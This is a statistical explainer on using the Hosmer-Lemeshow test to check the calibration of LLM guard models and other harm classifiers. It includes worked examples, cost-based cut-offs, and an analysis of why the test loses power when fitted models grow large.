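# Can the Hosmer-Lemeshow test detect miscalibration in AI safety classifiers?

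## What calibration means for a classifier that watches for harm

The Hosmer-Lemeshow (HL) test is a statistical test of whether a model's predicted probabilities match the observed outcomes. David Hosmer and Stanley Lemeshow published it in 1980 for logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs and converts the total into a probability. It is still common in risk prediction. The test sorts cases by predicted probability, splits them into groups, and compares the expected and observed numbers of events in each group.

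A harm classifier is a learned model that estimates the probability that a prompt or response is harmful. Harm classifiers built on a language model are called guard models, and chatbot operators use them to screen what users type and what the chatbot replies. Risk estimators are similar, but they output the probability of an unsafe outcome that is still uncertain, instead of a label for a finished text. We can ask of all these models, as Hosmer and Lemeshow did of logistic regressions, whether events given a probability of 0.8 occur 80% of the time.

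### How a guard model arrives at a score

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before it writes each token, it computes a raw score called a logit for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum. Developers train a guard model to answer an instruction with a fixed word, such as "safe" or "unsafe", so the probability of each label is a by-product. *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual way to recover it, which is to keep only the logits of the two label words and apply softmax to those.

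$$p = \frac{e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}}}{e^{z_{\text{safe}}} + e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}}}$$

The score depends only on the difference between the two logits. If the logit for "unsafe" is 2 higher, the score is 0.88. Some guards use "yes" and "no" or "harmful" and "unharmful" instead. A guard may classify a user's prompt alone or a chatbot's response together with the prompt.

Some guards compute their scores differently. *TWGuard* (2026) takes the first token's probability under the full softmax, without renormalising. Na (2026), in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, uses a small classification layer instead of label words to produce the probability. LLaDA-Guard, introduced in *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026), estimates how likely the text would be if it were unsafe and if it were safe, then converts the ratio into a probability. Developers disagree about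 whether every guard has a usable score. Wang and Li (2025), in *OpenGuardrails*, argue that nobody can set a threshold on Qwen3Guard, a competitor to their own system, because it writes its verdict as a line of structured text. Lek and colleagues nevertheless computed ranking and calibration figures for Qwen3Guard.

The simplest way to use the score is to block anything at or above a single cut-off and pass the rest. According to *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), 0.5 is the common default. *BanglaVeilGuard* (2026) refuses a prompt when the unsafe score reaches 0.43, sends it to a human reviewer when no label has a probability above 0.55, and allows the rest. Na's guard runs again after every sentence of a reply and stops the reply once the score crosses the cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.5, it interrupted 95.0% of harmful replies and 28.5% of benign ones.

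### Calibration and ranking

A score $S$ is calibrated when, for every value $p$ that it takes,

$$P(Y = 1 \mid S = p) = p,$$

where $Y = 1$ marks a text that is truly harmful. (In practice that means a human labeller or a benchmark's rules marked it so.) Among texts with a score of $p$, a fraction $p$ turn out harmful, and any departure from this is miscalibration. The definition concerns groups of cases, so no single text can show that a score of 0.8 was wrong. Weather forecasters met the problem long ago. Silva Filho, Song and colleagues (2021), in *A survey on how to assess and improve predicted class probabilities*, reproduce a table of 123 rain forecasts published in 1920. Of the 15 forecasts between 40% and 49%, rain followed 8, or 53%, so those forecasts ran a little low.

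Much of the work on guard models uses a looser definition, which compares the model's accuracy with its confidence, meaning the probability of whichever label it chose. A classifier can meet this definition and still misstate the rate of harm. Suppose 100 texts have a score of 0.8 and 70 of them are harmful, while another 100 have a score of 0.2 and 10 are harmful. Confidence is 0.8 throughout, and the verdict is right in 70 + 90 = 160 of 200 cases, or 80%. Yet both scores overstate the rate of harm by ten percentage points. Silva Filho and colleagues call the two definitions equivalent for two classes, which this example contradicts, though they also note that error figures based on them differ even in that case. The HL test uses the predicted probability of harm, so it needs the stricter definition.

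Calibration is also separate from ranking, the ability to give harmful texts higher scores than harmless ones. If 100 of 1,000 texts are harmful, a classifier that scores every harmful text 0.40 and every harmless text 0.30 ranks them perfectly. But it is badly calibrated, because all of the texts at 0.40 are harmful and none of those at 0.30 are. With a cut-off of 0.5, it blocks nothing. A classifier that scores all 1,000 texts 0.10 is perfectly calibrated, because 10% of them are harmful, but it can't distinguish the harmful texts from the harmless ones.

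Stretching or squeezing a classifier's scores without reordering them changes its calibration but not its ranking. The standard method is temperature scaling, which divides the log-odds of the score, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, by a constant $T$. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) fitted one temperature to each of six general-purpose language models used as moderators. This reduced calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0 without changing the order of the texts. Good ranking doesn't guarantee good calibration in dedicated guard models either. In the comparison by Lek and colleagues, Qwen3Guard ranked unsafe texts best on average but had a larger calibration error than LLaDA-Guard.

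### Where to put the cut-off

Calibration matters because it lets an operator derive the cut-off from costs. Let a miss (a harmful text that gets through) cost $c_M$ and a false alarm (a harmless text blocked) cost $c_F$. If a text is harmful with probability $p$, passing it costs $p\,c_M$ on average and blocking it costs $(1-p)\,c_F$. Blocking is cheaper when

$$p > t^* = \frac{c_F}{c_F + c_M}.$$

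In an example from Silva Filho and colleagues, false alarms are four times as bad as misses, so the cut-off is 0.8. An operator worried about dangerous content would instead treat misses as worse, and if they were nine times as bad as false alarms, the cut-off would be 0.1.

Now suppose the guard is overconfident and its log-odds are three times too large, which is near the low end of the temperatures Hu fitted (2.7 to 9.0). A text with a score of 0.1 is then harmful with probability 0.32, so an operator who sets the cut-off at 0.1 blocks only texts whose true probability is at least 0.32. A text with a true probability of 0.25 gets through, at an expected loss equal to 2.25 false alarms, when blocking it would have meant an expected loss of 0.75. The right cut-off on the raw score would have been about 0.0014. If misses and false alarms are equally bad, the same overconfidence does no damage,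 because the right cut-off is 0.5, where the log-odds are zero and scaling doesn't change them. An evaluation based only on verdicts at 0.5 can therefore miss the problem.

Another way to choose a cut-off is to search for a good one on labelled data. *SEA-SafeguardBench* did this for two fine-tuned guards, ShieldGemma 9B and LlamaGuard-3 8B, using F1, which combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of harmful texts caught. F1 peaked at a cut-off of around 0.1. With calibrated scores, the best cut-off is half the F1 achieved there, so a peak at 0.1 would imply an F1 of only about 0.2. Lek and colleagues measured average F1 scores of 0.75 and 0.78 for these guards on other benchmarks, at a cut-off of 0.5. The overconfidence just described would lower the cut-off at which F1 peaks. The search has to be repeated whenever the costs change, while a calibrated score only needs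 a new value of $t^*$.

A reviewer adds a third option. If a review costs $c_R$ and the reviewer is always right, passing has the lowest expected cost when $p$ is below $c_R/c_M$, blocking has the lowest when $p$ is above $1 - c_R/c_F$, and the texts in between go to the reviewer. With costs of 9 for a miss, 1 for a false alarm and 0.3 for a review, the reviewer gets texts with $p$ between 0.03 and 0.70. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) analyzes a version in which the model estimates its own chance of being correct. If an error costs four times as much as a review, the model should escalate whenever that chance is below 75%. The paper proves that a constant bias in the estimate shifts the effective threshold by the same amount, so a model that overestimates its chance of being correct by ten percentage points acts whenever the true chance is above 65%. It also proves that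 expected cost rises with the size of the bias.

A guard can be calibrated on a balanced benchmark but badly miscalibrated in use, because calibration depends on the stream of text as well as on the model. The base rate, the share of cases that are truly harmful, does not appear in the formula for $t^*$ because a calibrated $p$ already reflects it. But LLaDA-Guard's conversion from a ratio to a probability assumes that harmful and harmless texts are equally common. Even if its likelihoods were exact, a score of 0.9 would mean a probability of about 0.08 in traffic where 1% of texts are harmful.

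### Measuring the gap

Few texts share exactly the same score, so nobody can observe $P(Y=1 \mid S=p)$ directly. Comparing overall averages can hide large errors. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found that GPT-5-mini's average estimate of its own accuracy, 80%, nearly matched its actual 78%, but the gaps on individual conditions ranged from −38 to +27 points. The usual remedy is to group cases with similar scores into bands that have either equal width or equal numbers of cases. A reliability diagram plots each group's observed rate of harm against its mean score, and calibrated scores lie near the diagonal.

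The expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number, the average absolute gap weighted by group size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\left|\bar{y}_m - \bar{s}_m\right|$$

Here $n_m$ of the $N$ cases fall in group $m$, with observed rate $\bar{y}_m$ and mean score $\bar{s}_m$. The classifier with scores of 0.30 and 0.40 has an ECE of 0.9 × 0.30 + 0.1 × 0.60 = 0.33. Silva Filho and colleagues work through a toy example with 30 cases in five groups:

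| Cases | Mean score | Observed rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| 7 | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| 7 | 0.77 | 0.29 | 0.48 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.05 |

The ECE is 0.187, and well over half of it comes from the fourth group. Some of these gaps are very weak evidence of miscalibration. In the group of three, a calibrated model would produce at most one positive about 40% of the time, but in the fourth group it would produce at most two positives less than 1% of the time.

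ECE alone doesn't make this distinction. As *Calibration tests beyond classification* (2022) points out, even a calibrated model usually has a non-zero ECE estimate, because the data are random. For a perfectly calibrated guard with scores spread evenly from 0 to 1, the estimate would average about 0.07 with 200 texts in ten equal groups, and about 0.007 with 20,000 texts.

### From a gap to a test

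An analyst can use a hypothesis test to check whether the gaps are larger than chance would produce. The null hypothesis here is that the model is calibrated, and the test statistic grows with the gaps. The p-value is the probability of getting a statistic at least as large as the one observed if the null hypothesis is true. By convention, the analyst rejects the null hypothesis when the p-value is below 0.05. This threshold is meant to hold the type I error rate, which is how often the test rejects a calibrated model, at 5%.

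If the guard is calibrated and gives each text in a group of 100 a score of 0.2, the expected number of harmful texts is 20, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{100 \times 0.2 \times 0.8} = 4$. If labellers find 28, the count is two standard deviations too high, and the square of two is 4. The chi-squared distribution describes how large such squares, or sums of them, become by chance. Its single parameter, the degrees of freedom, is the number of independent squares in the sum. With one degree of freedom, the value exceeds 3.84 by chance in 5% of samples, so 4 is just enough to reject calibration at the 5% level. With ten degrees of freedom, the threshold is 18.31. The HL statistic is the sum of these squares over the groups.

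Power is how often the test rejects a model that is miscalibrated to a stated degree. If the true rate of harm in that group is 28%, the test rejects a little over half the time with 100 texts and about 97% of the time with 400. Power therefore has no meaning until someone specifies how large an error is worth finding, and *Evidence, Calibration, and Stability* (2026) builds such a minimum discrepancy into its definition. A failure to reject may only mean that the sample was small. With very large samples, *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) notes, rejection becomes inevitable because no real model is perfectly calibrated. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) describes a test that guarantees its rate of false rejections (type I errors) at any sample size, but warns that such tests are often conservative and can lose power.

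These calculations treat the scores as fixed before anyone looks at the labels. That holds for held-out data, which played no part in estimating the model, but not for fitting data, which was used to estimate it. Fitting pulls the predictions towards the outcomes, so the gaps shrink and the squares are no longer independent. Hosmer and Lemeshow designed their test for a logistic regression checked on its own fitting data.

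Separating fitting data from test data takes some care with guard models. Hu reports that two of the guards in *Safety-Flag*, WildGuard and Aegis, were trained on data that overlaps with the benchmarks of the same name, and therefore lists those results separately. Data used for recalibration, the adjustment of scores after training, also count as fitting data. Hu chose each temperature on one half of the items and measured ECE on the other.

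The HL test can lose power as a logistic regression gains parameters, if it is run on the same data used to fit the regression. The guard models that Lek and colleagues compared have between 0.6 billion and 27 billion parameters. The test needs only scores and labels, so anyone can run it on these models, but does it lose power there too?

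## How to run the Hosmer-Lemeshow test

Pearson's chi-squared test, an older check on logistic regressions, compares observed and expected events among cases with identical inputs. It needs many cases for each combination of inputs, which is realistic if the inputs are only sex and marital status. Once a model includes age or weight, almost every patient has a unique combination. The statistics package Stata runs both this test and the Hosmer-Lemeshow test with the command *estat gof*. In an example on the command's manual page, a typical model of 189 births has 182 different combinations of inputs.

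Hosmer and Lemeshow solved this in 1980 by grouping patients by predicted risk instead. In *A review of goodness of fit statistics* (1982), they recommended one statistic and calculated it for deaths among intensive-care patients. Guard models have the same problem as clinical models with continuous inputs, because two users rarely type exactly the same prompt.

### The procedure

The analyst needs a score and a label for each text, preferably from held-out data.

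1. Sort the texts by score.
2. Split the sorted list into $G$ groups, usually ten of equal size, and keep texts with identical scores together.
3. Count the harmful texts in each group. This is the observed count, $O_g$.
4. Add up the scores in each group. This is the expected count, $E_g$. Dividing it by the number of texts in the group, $n_g$, gives the mean score, $\bar{p}_g$.
5. Calculate the statistic:

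$$\hat{C} = \sum_{g=1}^{G} \frac{(O_g - E_g)^2}{n_g\,\bar{p}_g\,(1-\bar{p}_g)}$$

6. Compare it with a chi-squared distribution. The degrees of freedom are $G$ for held-out data and $G-2$ for a logistic regression checked on its fitting data.

The denominator is the variance the count would have if every text in the group were harmful with probability $\bar{p}_g$. Some papers, including *A safe Hosmer-Lemeshow test* (Henzi, Puke and colleagues, 2023), calculate (observed − expected)²/expected separately for the harmful and harmless texts in each group and add up the results, which gives the same total.

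The chi-squared distribution is only an approximation here, and small expected counts make it unreliable. *A Comparison of Goodness-of-Fit Tests for the Logistic Regression Model* (Hosmer, Hosmer and colleagues, 1997) mentions five as a typical minimum for tests of this kind, which applies to the expected counts of both harmless and harmful texts. The SAS package offers some protection by merging the last two groups if the last one is no more than half the intended size, and it requires at least three groups (SAS Institute, *The Hosmer-Lemeshow Goodness-of-Fit Test*, 1999).

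### A worked example

Suppose a guard model scores 1,000 held-out texts, and the analyst sorts them into ten groups of 100. The numbers are invented.

| Group | Mean score | Expected harmful | Observed harmful | Gap | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 2 | 3 | +1 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 5 | 7 | +2 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 10 | 13 | +3 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 20 | 24 | +4 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.35 | 35 | 37 | +2 | 0.18 |
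| 6 | 0.50 | 50 | 49 | −1 | 0.04 |
| 7 | 0.65 | 65 | 60 | −5 | 1.10 |
| 8 | 0.80 | 80 | 72 | −8 | 4.00 |
| 9 | 0.90 | 90 | 81 | −9 | 9.00 |
| 10 | 0.97 | 97 | 90 | −7 | 16.84 |
| Total | | 454 | 436 | −18 | 34.5 |

For the eighth group, the variance is 100 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 16 and the squared gap is 64, so the group contributes 64 / 16 = 4 to the statistic. The total of 34.5 is far above 18.31, the 5% threshold for ten degrees of freedom. A calibrated guard would produce a statistic at least this large about 1.5 times in 10,000, so the analyst rejects calibration.

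The three highest groups contribute 29.8 of the 34.5. The tenth group alone contributes almost half, although its gap is smaller than those of the eighth and ninth. If scores of 0.97 were right, the number of harmful texts in a group of 100 would usually be close to 97, with a standard deviation of only 1.7. The same gap of seven texts at a mean score of 0.50 would contribute less than 2. The tenth group's gap is also large relative to its number of harmless texts, since the guard's scores implied 3 and there were 10.

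The ECE doesn't use the variance, so it weights the gaps differently from the Hosmer-Lemeshow statistic. The absolute gaps add up to 42 texts in 1,000, so the ECE is 0.042. The tenth group accounts for only a sixth of that.

The statistic squares the differences between predicted and observed counts, so it doesn't show whether the scores are too high or too low, but the table does. Texts with low scores are harmful a little more often than the guard predicts, and texts with high scores are harmful less often, so the guard is overconfident. An operator who automatically blocks texts that score 0.9 or higher would block more harmless ones than the scores suggest.

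In this example, the first group has only 2 expected harmful texts and the tenth only 3 expected harmless ones, both below the usual minimum of five. In the tenth group, this exaggerates the evidence against calibration. If each text has a 3% chance of being harmless, the exact probability of finding ten or more harmless texts is about 1 in 1,100, but the normal approximation behind the chi-squared calculation gives about 1 in 50,000. Merging the two lowest groups and the two highest brings every expected count to at least five. With eight groups, the statistic falls to 29.7, which is above the threshold of 15.51, so the test still rejects good calibration.

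### Degrees of freedom

If a model is calibrated, each group of held-out texts contributes the square of a roughly standard normal variable, and the groups are independent. The sum therefore roughly follows a chi-squared distribution with $G$ degrees of freedom, however many parameters the model has.

Simulations support this. Henzi and colleagues generated outcomes from known probabilities and ran the HL test on those probabilities with ten equal-sized groups. It rejected 6.2% of the time with 1,024 cases and between 4.5% and 5.0% with 2,048 or more. In *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction*, Ebrahim (2026) ran a similar check on large neural networks that predict patients' risks from tables of data. When outcomes were generated from the networks' own predicted risks, so that the predictions were calibrated by construction, the test rejected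 5.4% of the time for one network and 5.8% for another. The test's type I error rate therefore seems to stay close to 5% even when the learned model is large.

Fitting data are more complicated. Fitting a logistic regression with an intercept by maximum likelihood, the standard method, makes the total expected count equal the total observed count. The gaps must then add up to zero, so nine of them determine the tenth. The other coefficients constrain the gaps too, but not in a way that lines up neatly with the groups. Surjanovic, Lockhart and Loughin (2020), in *A Generalized Hosmer-Lemeshow Goodness-of-Fit Test*, give the large-sample result for a model with $d$ parameters, including the intercept:

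$$\hat{C} \;\to\; \chi^2_{G-d} + \sum_{j=1}^{d} \lambda_j\,\chi^2_{1j}$$

The first term is a chi-squared variable with $G-d$ degrees of freedom. The second is a weighted sum of $d$ squares, with weights $\lambda_j$ that depend on the true coefficients and the distribution of the inputs, so it has no standard table. Hosmer and Lemeshow found in simulations that, in various settings, the weighted sum behaved much like a chi-squared variable with $d-2$ degrees of freedom. Adding the degrees of freedom of the two terms gives $G-2$.

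The $G-2$ rule is therefore an approximation, and it fails in larger regressions, which causes the loss of power mentioned earlier. The theory also requires more groups than parameters, a condition that Surjanovic and colleagues say references to the test often omit. An analyst cannot meet this condition for a guard model with billions of parameters, so the $G-2$ rule has no basis for testing such a model on its own training data.

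Using the wrong degrees of freedom can change the result. With ten groups, a statistic of 17 has a p-value of 0.030 on 8 degrees of freedom and 0.074 on 10. An analyst who uses 8 for held-out data will reject a calibrated model about 11% of the time instead of 5%. Nattino, Lemeshow and colleagues (2017) give both rules in *Assessing the calibration of dichotomous outcome models with the calibration belt*, but the mistake is easy to make because Stata uses $G-2$ unless the user adds the "outsample" option, and SAS also subtracts 2 by default.

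An example in the Stata manual shows why the choice of data matters even more. It splits the 189 births at random, fits a model of low birth weight to 94 of them, and tests the model on both halves. The statistic is 5.64 with 8 degrees of freedom (p = 0.69) on the fitting half and 29.30 with 10 degrees of freedom (p = 0.001) on the held-out half. The two extra degrees of freedom are far too few to explain the difference. The model has nine parameters estimated from only 94 births, so it has probably fitted noise. Its ranking is also worse on the held-out half.

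The exact p-value of 0.001 is not very reliable, however, because the held-out groups contain only nine or ten births each. In one group, the model predicts 0.4 cases of low birth weight but there are 2, which adds nearly 7 to the statistic.

### How the grouping changes the answer

Equal-sized groups are the default, but an analyst can instead divide the probability scale into equal-width bands, such as 0 to 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.2. Hosmer and colleagues call the statistic $\hat{C}$ for equal-sized groups and $\hat{H}$ for equal-width bands. *A comparative analysis of predictive models of morbidity in intensive care unit* notes that analysts generally prefer equal-sized groups because this avoids empty groups.

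Equal-sized groups can be a poor fit for a guard model. Suppose 90% of the texts in ordinary traffic have scores below 0.05. Nine of the ten groups then lie below 0.05, and the tenth runs from 0.05 to 1. Most of the cut-offs an operator might consider fall inside that last group, where having more harmful texts than predicted at scores near 0.2 can cancel out having fewer than predicted near 0.9. Equal-width bands would keep those scores apart, but some bands might hold only a few texts.

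The choice of groups determines which errors the test can detect, because overestimates and underestimates in the same group cancel out. In the worked example, if the analyst puts all 1,000 texts in a single group, the test compares 454 expected harmful texts with 436 observed. The statistic is 1.3, well below the threshold of 3.84 for one degree of freedom. With five groups of 200, the statistic is 28.6, well above the threshold of 11.07.

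Small changes to the group boundaries can also change the result. Hosmer and colleagues fitted the same logistic regression to the birth data in six statistics packages, after adding small random amounts to the mothers' ages and weights so that tied predictions wouldn't cause differences. All six packages produced the same coefficients and used ten groups, but they drew the boundaries differently. The HL statistic ranged from 11.83 (p = 0.159) to 18.11 (p = 0.020), and the test rejected the model in one package.

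Changing the number of groups has a similar effect. On the website of the training company Statistical Horizons, the statistician Paul Allison describes a model of whether 753 women were in the labour force. The test's p-value was 0.11 with nine groups, 0.0499 with ten and 0.64 with eleven.

The most thorough demonstration comes from Henzi and colleagues, who used 2005 records of 30,000 credit-card holders in Taiwan, 22% of whom defaulted. They fitted a logistic regression to 12,000 people, used another 12,000 for recalibration, and tested the predictions on the remaining 6,000. They ran the HL test 80 times on each set of predictions, using every number of groups from 5 to 20 and five rules for forming them. One rule used equal-width bands, and the other four were versions of equal-sized groups.

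For the original regression, all 80 p-values were close to zero. The researchers then recalibrated the predictions with isotonic regression, which replaces each score with the value of a rising step function fitted to the observed default rates. After that, the p-values ranged from 0 to 0.91. Averaging 100 such functions, each fitted to a random resample of the data, only narrowed the range to 0 to 0.53. Henzi and colleagues point out that a researcher could pick whichever result they wanted. They propose an alternative test that uses e-values, a measure of evidence, and doesn't require such groups.

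Tied scores cause much of the trouble. A step function gives many people the same score, and the grouping rules differ in where they put people whose score falls on a boundary. With ten groups, the p-value for the isotonic predictions was 0.26 when tied cases went into the lower group and 0.67 when they went into the upper one. Two other rules sorted tied cases by outcome and then split them. The one that listed defaulters first gave a p-value of 0.00 for every number of groups.

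That rule is hard to defend because it uses the outcomes to form the groups. It accounts for 16 of the 24 rejections at the 5% level. But even without both outcome-sorted rules, the p-values still vary widely, from 0.00 with seven equal-width bands to 0.91 with twelve equal-sized groups. Guard scores rounded to two decimal places would create the same kind of ties.

The grouping did not affect the test result for the original regression, which was badly miscalibrated. It determined the result only after recalibration, when the remaining errors were small. An analyst can reduce this problem by choosing the number of groups, the type of group and the treatment of ties before seeing any labels, and by publishing the full table of groups along with the p-value.

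### What a non-significant result leaves open

A non-significant result means only that the gaps between predicted and observed outcomes were not clearly larger than chance would produce in that sample with those groups. If a model is perfectly calibrated, its p-values are spread roughly evenly between 0 and 1, so 0.6 is no better a sign than 0.3. Researchers still often treat a high p-value as proof of good calibration. For example, *Risk factors analysis and risk prediction model establishment for heterotopic ossification*, a clinical paper about abnormal bone growth after elbow surgery, reports a p-value of 0.610 and concludes that the model "had good calibration".

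If the worked example had 300 texts instead of 1,000, with the same rates in every group, the statistic would be about 10.4, and the test would fail to reject a guard whose scores were just as wrong. Because the statistic depends on sample size, an analyst can't use it to rank two guards if their test sets differ in size. *Risk Prediction Models for New Vertebral Fracture After Vertebral Augmentation*, a systematic review, warns that the test has low power in small samples and is not sufficient evidence on its own. In Ebrahim's simulations, which covered several sample sizes, the test rejected only 35% of the time when predicted risks were wrong by an average of one percentage point.

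*A Cross‐Nationally Validated Nomogram for Cardiometabolic Multimorbidity in Overweight/Obese Older Adults* tested a model built on Chinese data in a cohort outside China, where 1.514 times as many people developed the condition as the model predicted. The HL test did not detect this miscalibration, giving a statistic of 6.632 and a p-value of 0.577. The p-value should have been even higher, because the researchers used 8 degrees of freedom instead of 10. They attributed the
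result to the test's limited power to detect errors in the overall level of risk.

That explanation works only if the model predicted about 25 events or fewer. The HL statistic is at least the squared total gap divided by the total variance. Here the gap is 0.514 times the expected number of events and the variance is less than that number, so the statistic must be at least 0.264 times the expected number. If the model predicted more than about 25 events, the statistic would be above 6.632, so that value must have come from different predictions, perhaps recalibrated ones. Comparing the observed and expected totals takes a few seconds and would have exposed the problem either way.

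A higher HL p-value doesn't mean that one model is better than another, either. In Allison's labour-force example, adding the square of work experience improved the model (p = 0.002 for the new term), but the HL p-value with nine groups fell from 0.11 to 0.06. Adding an interaction that was not significant (p = 0.68) raised the HL p-value with ten groups from 0.05 to 0.33.

The test cannot detect differences in how often texts with the same score are harmful. Suppose a group contains 50 English texts and 50 Bengali texts, all with a score of 0.2. If 5 of the English texts and 15 of the Bengali ones are harmful, the group has exactly the 20 harmful texts expected and adds nothing to the statistic. The guard is calibrated at that score by the definition used here, but 0.2 is twice the actual rate for the English texts and too low for the Bengali ones.

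The birth data may contain errors of this kind. Ebrahim and El-Kotory (2026), in *Benchmarking Goodness-of-Fit and Calibration Algorithms for Logistic Regression Classifiers*, refitted the model that Hosmer and colleagues had run through six packages. Later analysis found that the effect of a mother's weight varies with her age and with whether she smokes, but the model leaves out both interactions. The HL test did not reject the model (p = 0.26). An analyst who wants to know whether a guard is calibrated for each language or type of harm has to run the test separately on each.

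## Why the test weakens as the fitted model grows

Adding inputs to a logistic regression adds parameters. If the amount of data stays the same, the Hosmer-Lemeshow test can then become less likely to reject the model on the data used to fit it, whether or not the model is correct. Surjanovic and Loughin (2021), in *Improving the Hosmer-Lemeshow Goodness-of-Fit Test in Large Models with Replicated Trials*, found that this happens when the data contain replicates, which are several outcomes observed at the same input values. For example, a medical data set has replicates if ten patients share the same sex, age group and smoking status.

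### Simulations with a correct model

Surjanovic and Loughin generated outcomes from a logistic regression and then fitted a regression with the same inputs, so the form of the model was always correct. Each data set had 500 cases and 50, 100 or 500 distinct inputs, so each input occurred 10, 5 or 1 times. The model had between 2 and 25 parameters, including the intercept. They scaled the coefficients so that the predicted probabilities rarely fell outside 0.1 to 0.9, however many parameters there were, which kept the expected counts large enough for the chi-squared approximation. For each setting, they ran the test on 10,000 data sets, using ten groups and 8 degrees of freedom.

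If the $G-2$ rule were right, the statistic would have a mean of 8 and a variance of 16, and the test would reject 5% of the time. When the data contained replicates, all three fell as the model grew, and faster with ten cases per input than with five. Every chi-squared distribution has a variance equal to twice its mean, but the statistic no longer did, so changing the degrees of freedom would not fully fix the test. Simulations with 100 cases gave similar results.

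The theory behind the test requires more groups than parameters, so having too few groups could have caused the decline. Surjanovic and Loughin repeated the simulations with 26 groups, and the decline persisted.

The researchers also added a little random noise to the inputs, which turned exact copies into near-replicates. The decline was less severe with more noise, but it was still evident when the noise was small compared with the spread of the inputs. Counting exact duplicates can therefore miss the problem. Where there are exact duplicates, the researchers suggest dividing the number of cases by the number of distinct inputs, and they treat a ratio of 5 or more as considerable clustering. The 189 births in the Stata example have 182 distinct inputs, a ratio of 1.04.

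Because the statistic is too small for its threshold, the test rejects fewer wrong models as well as fewer correct ones. Surjanovic and Loughin argue that failing to reject a wrong model is the worse error when life-and-death decisions depend on the predictions. The journal version of their paper (Surjanovic and Loughin, 2024) adds an application to real data that supports the simulations.

### How fitting shrinks the gaps

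The reason lies in how maximum likelihood chooses the coefficients. Call the difference between an outcome and its predicted probability, $y_i - \hat p_i$, a residual. At the maximum, the residuals satisfy one equation for each of the $d$ parameters:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_{ij}\,(y_i - \hat p_i) = 0, \qquad j = 1, \dots, d,$$

where $x_{ij}$ is the value of input $j$ for case $i$. The equation for the intercept, where $x_{ij}$ is always 1, is what makes the expected and observed totals equal. For a yes-or-no input such as smoking, the expected number of events among smokers must equal the observed number. Each new parameter forces another such match on the fitting data, even if the true coefficient is zero.

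Replicates make these equations more restrictive. All cases with the same input have the same predicted probability, so the equations involve only the total residual at each of the $m$ distinct inputs. If $d = m$ and the inputs are not redundant, all $m$ totals must be zero. Suppose a data set contains ten texts for each of three types of prompt, and 2, 5 and 9 of the texts are harmful, respectively. A logistic regression with three parameters will predict exactly 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. If the grouping keeps tied scores together, every group has a gap of zero, so the HL statistic is zero. The true rates might be 0.3, 0.4 and 0.8, but no test based on these gaps could detect the errors.

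When $d$ is smaller than $m$, the equations remove only part of the variation. Two constraints that follow from them apply almost entirely to the HL groups. The intercept equation makes the ten gaps sum to zero. Multiplying each equation by its fitted coefficient and adding the results shows that the residuals, weighted by the predicted log-odds, also sum to zero. Because the test groups cases by predicted probability, cases in the same group have similar log-odds, so this second constraint is nearly a constraint on the ten gaps alone. That leaves $G-2$ free directions, which is a simple way to understand Hosmer and Lemeshow's rule.

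The remaining equations have no special connection to the groups. As a heuristic, suppose they remove the same share of the variation everywhere, which is about $d/m$. The variance of the gaps then shrinks by a factor of $1 - d/m$, and the average statistic for a correct model becomes

$$\text{mean of } \hat C \;\approx\; (G-2)\left(1 - \frac{d}{m}\right).$$

This isn't a theorem, but it fits the simulations. Replicates matter because $m$ counts distinct inputs, not cases. Raising $G$ from 10 to 26 doesn't help because the shrinkage factor does not contain $G$. Surjanovic and Loughin also checked part of the mechanism directly. They calculated the variance that the gaps should have after allowing for the fitted parameters, and for large models it tended to fall as the inputs became more tightly clustered. The variance in the HL formula stayed roughly constant. (Their generalised test uses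 the corrected variance.)

Surjanovic and colleagues published figures that allow a numerical check. They applied the HL formula to Poisson regression, which predicts counts, such as the number of accidents in a month, instead of yes-or-no outcomes. For each model size, they used 2,500 data sets of 100 cases with no replicates, so $m = 100$. The heuristic columns below assume that the statistic is $1 - d/m$ times a chi-squared variable with 8 degrees of freedom.

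| Parameters | Mean, simulated | Mean, heuristic | Type I error rate, simulated | Type I error rate, heuristic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.05 | 7.84 | 5.0% | 4.5% |
| 10 | 7.24 | 7.20 | 3.0% | 2.8% |
| 20 | 6.48 | 6.40 | 1.2% | 1.3% |
| 30 | 5.61 | 5.60 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 40 | 4.76 | 4.80 | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| 50 | 3.85 | 4.00 | 0.1% | 0.01% |

The simulation and the heuristic agree closely except on the error rate in the largest model. With 500 cases and 50 parameters, the simulated mean was 7.23 and the error rate was 3.0%, compared with 7.20 and 2.8% from the heuristic. The effect therefore depends on the number of parameters relative to the number of cases, so having 50 parameters is not a problem in itself.

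### Why replicates matter for logistic regression

In the Poisson simulations the test weakens even without replicates, but in logistic regression it weakens only with them. The difference probably comes from the denominator of the HL statistic. For a yes-or-no outcome, the variance is $p(1-p)$, which is largest at $p = 0.5$ and falls towards zero at either end. Fitting many parameters adds noise to the predicted probabilities and spreads them out, which multiplies the average of $\hat p(1-\hat p)$ by about $1 - d/n$, where $n$ is the total number of cases. In Poisson regression the estimated variance equals the predicted count, and fitting keeps the total of those counts equal to the observed total, so the denominator doesn't shrink in this way.

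For logistic regression, the statistic therefore changes by a factor of roughly

$$\frac{1 - d/m}{1 - d/n}.$$

Without replicates, $m = n$ and the two effects cancel. With 25 parameters and 500 cases, the factor is about 0.79 for 100 distinct inputs and 0.53 for 50. With 50 distinct inputs, the statistic for a correct model would average 4.2 instead of 8. Keeping the type I error rate near 5% would then require a threshold of about 8.2, but the analyst would still use 15.51.

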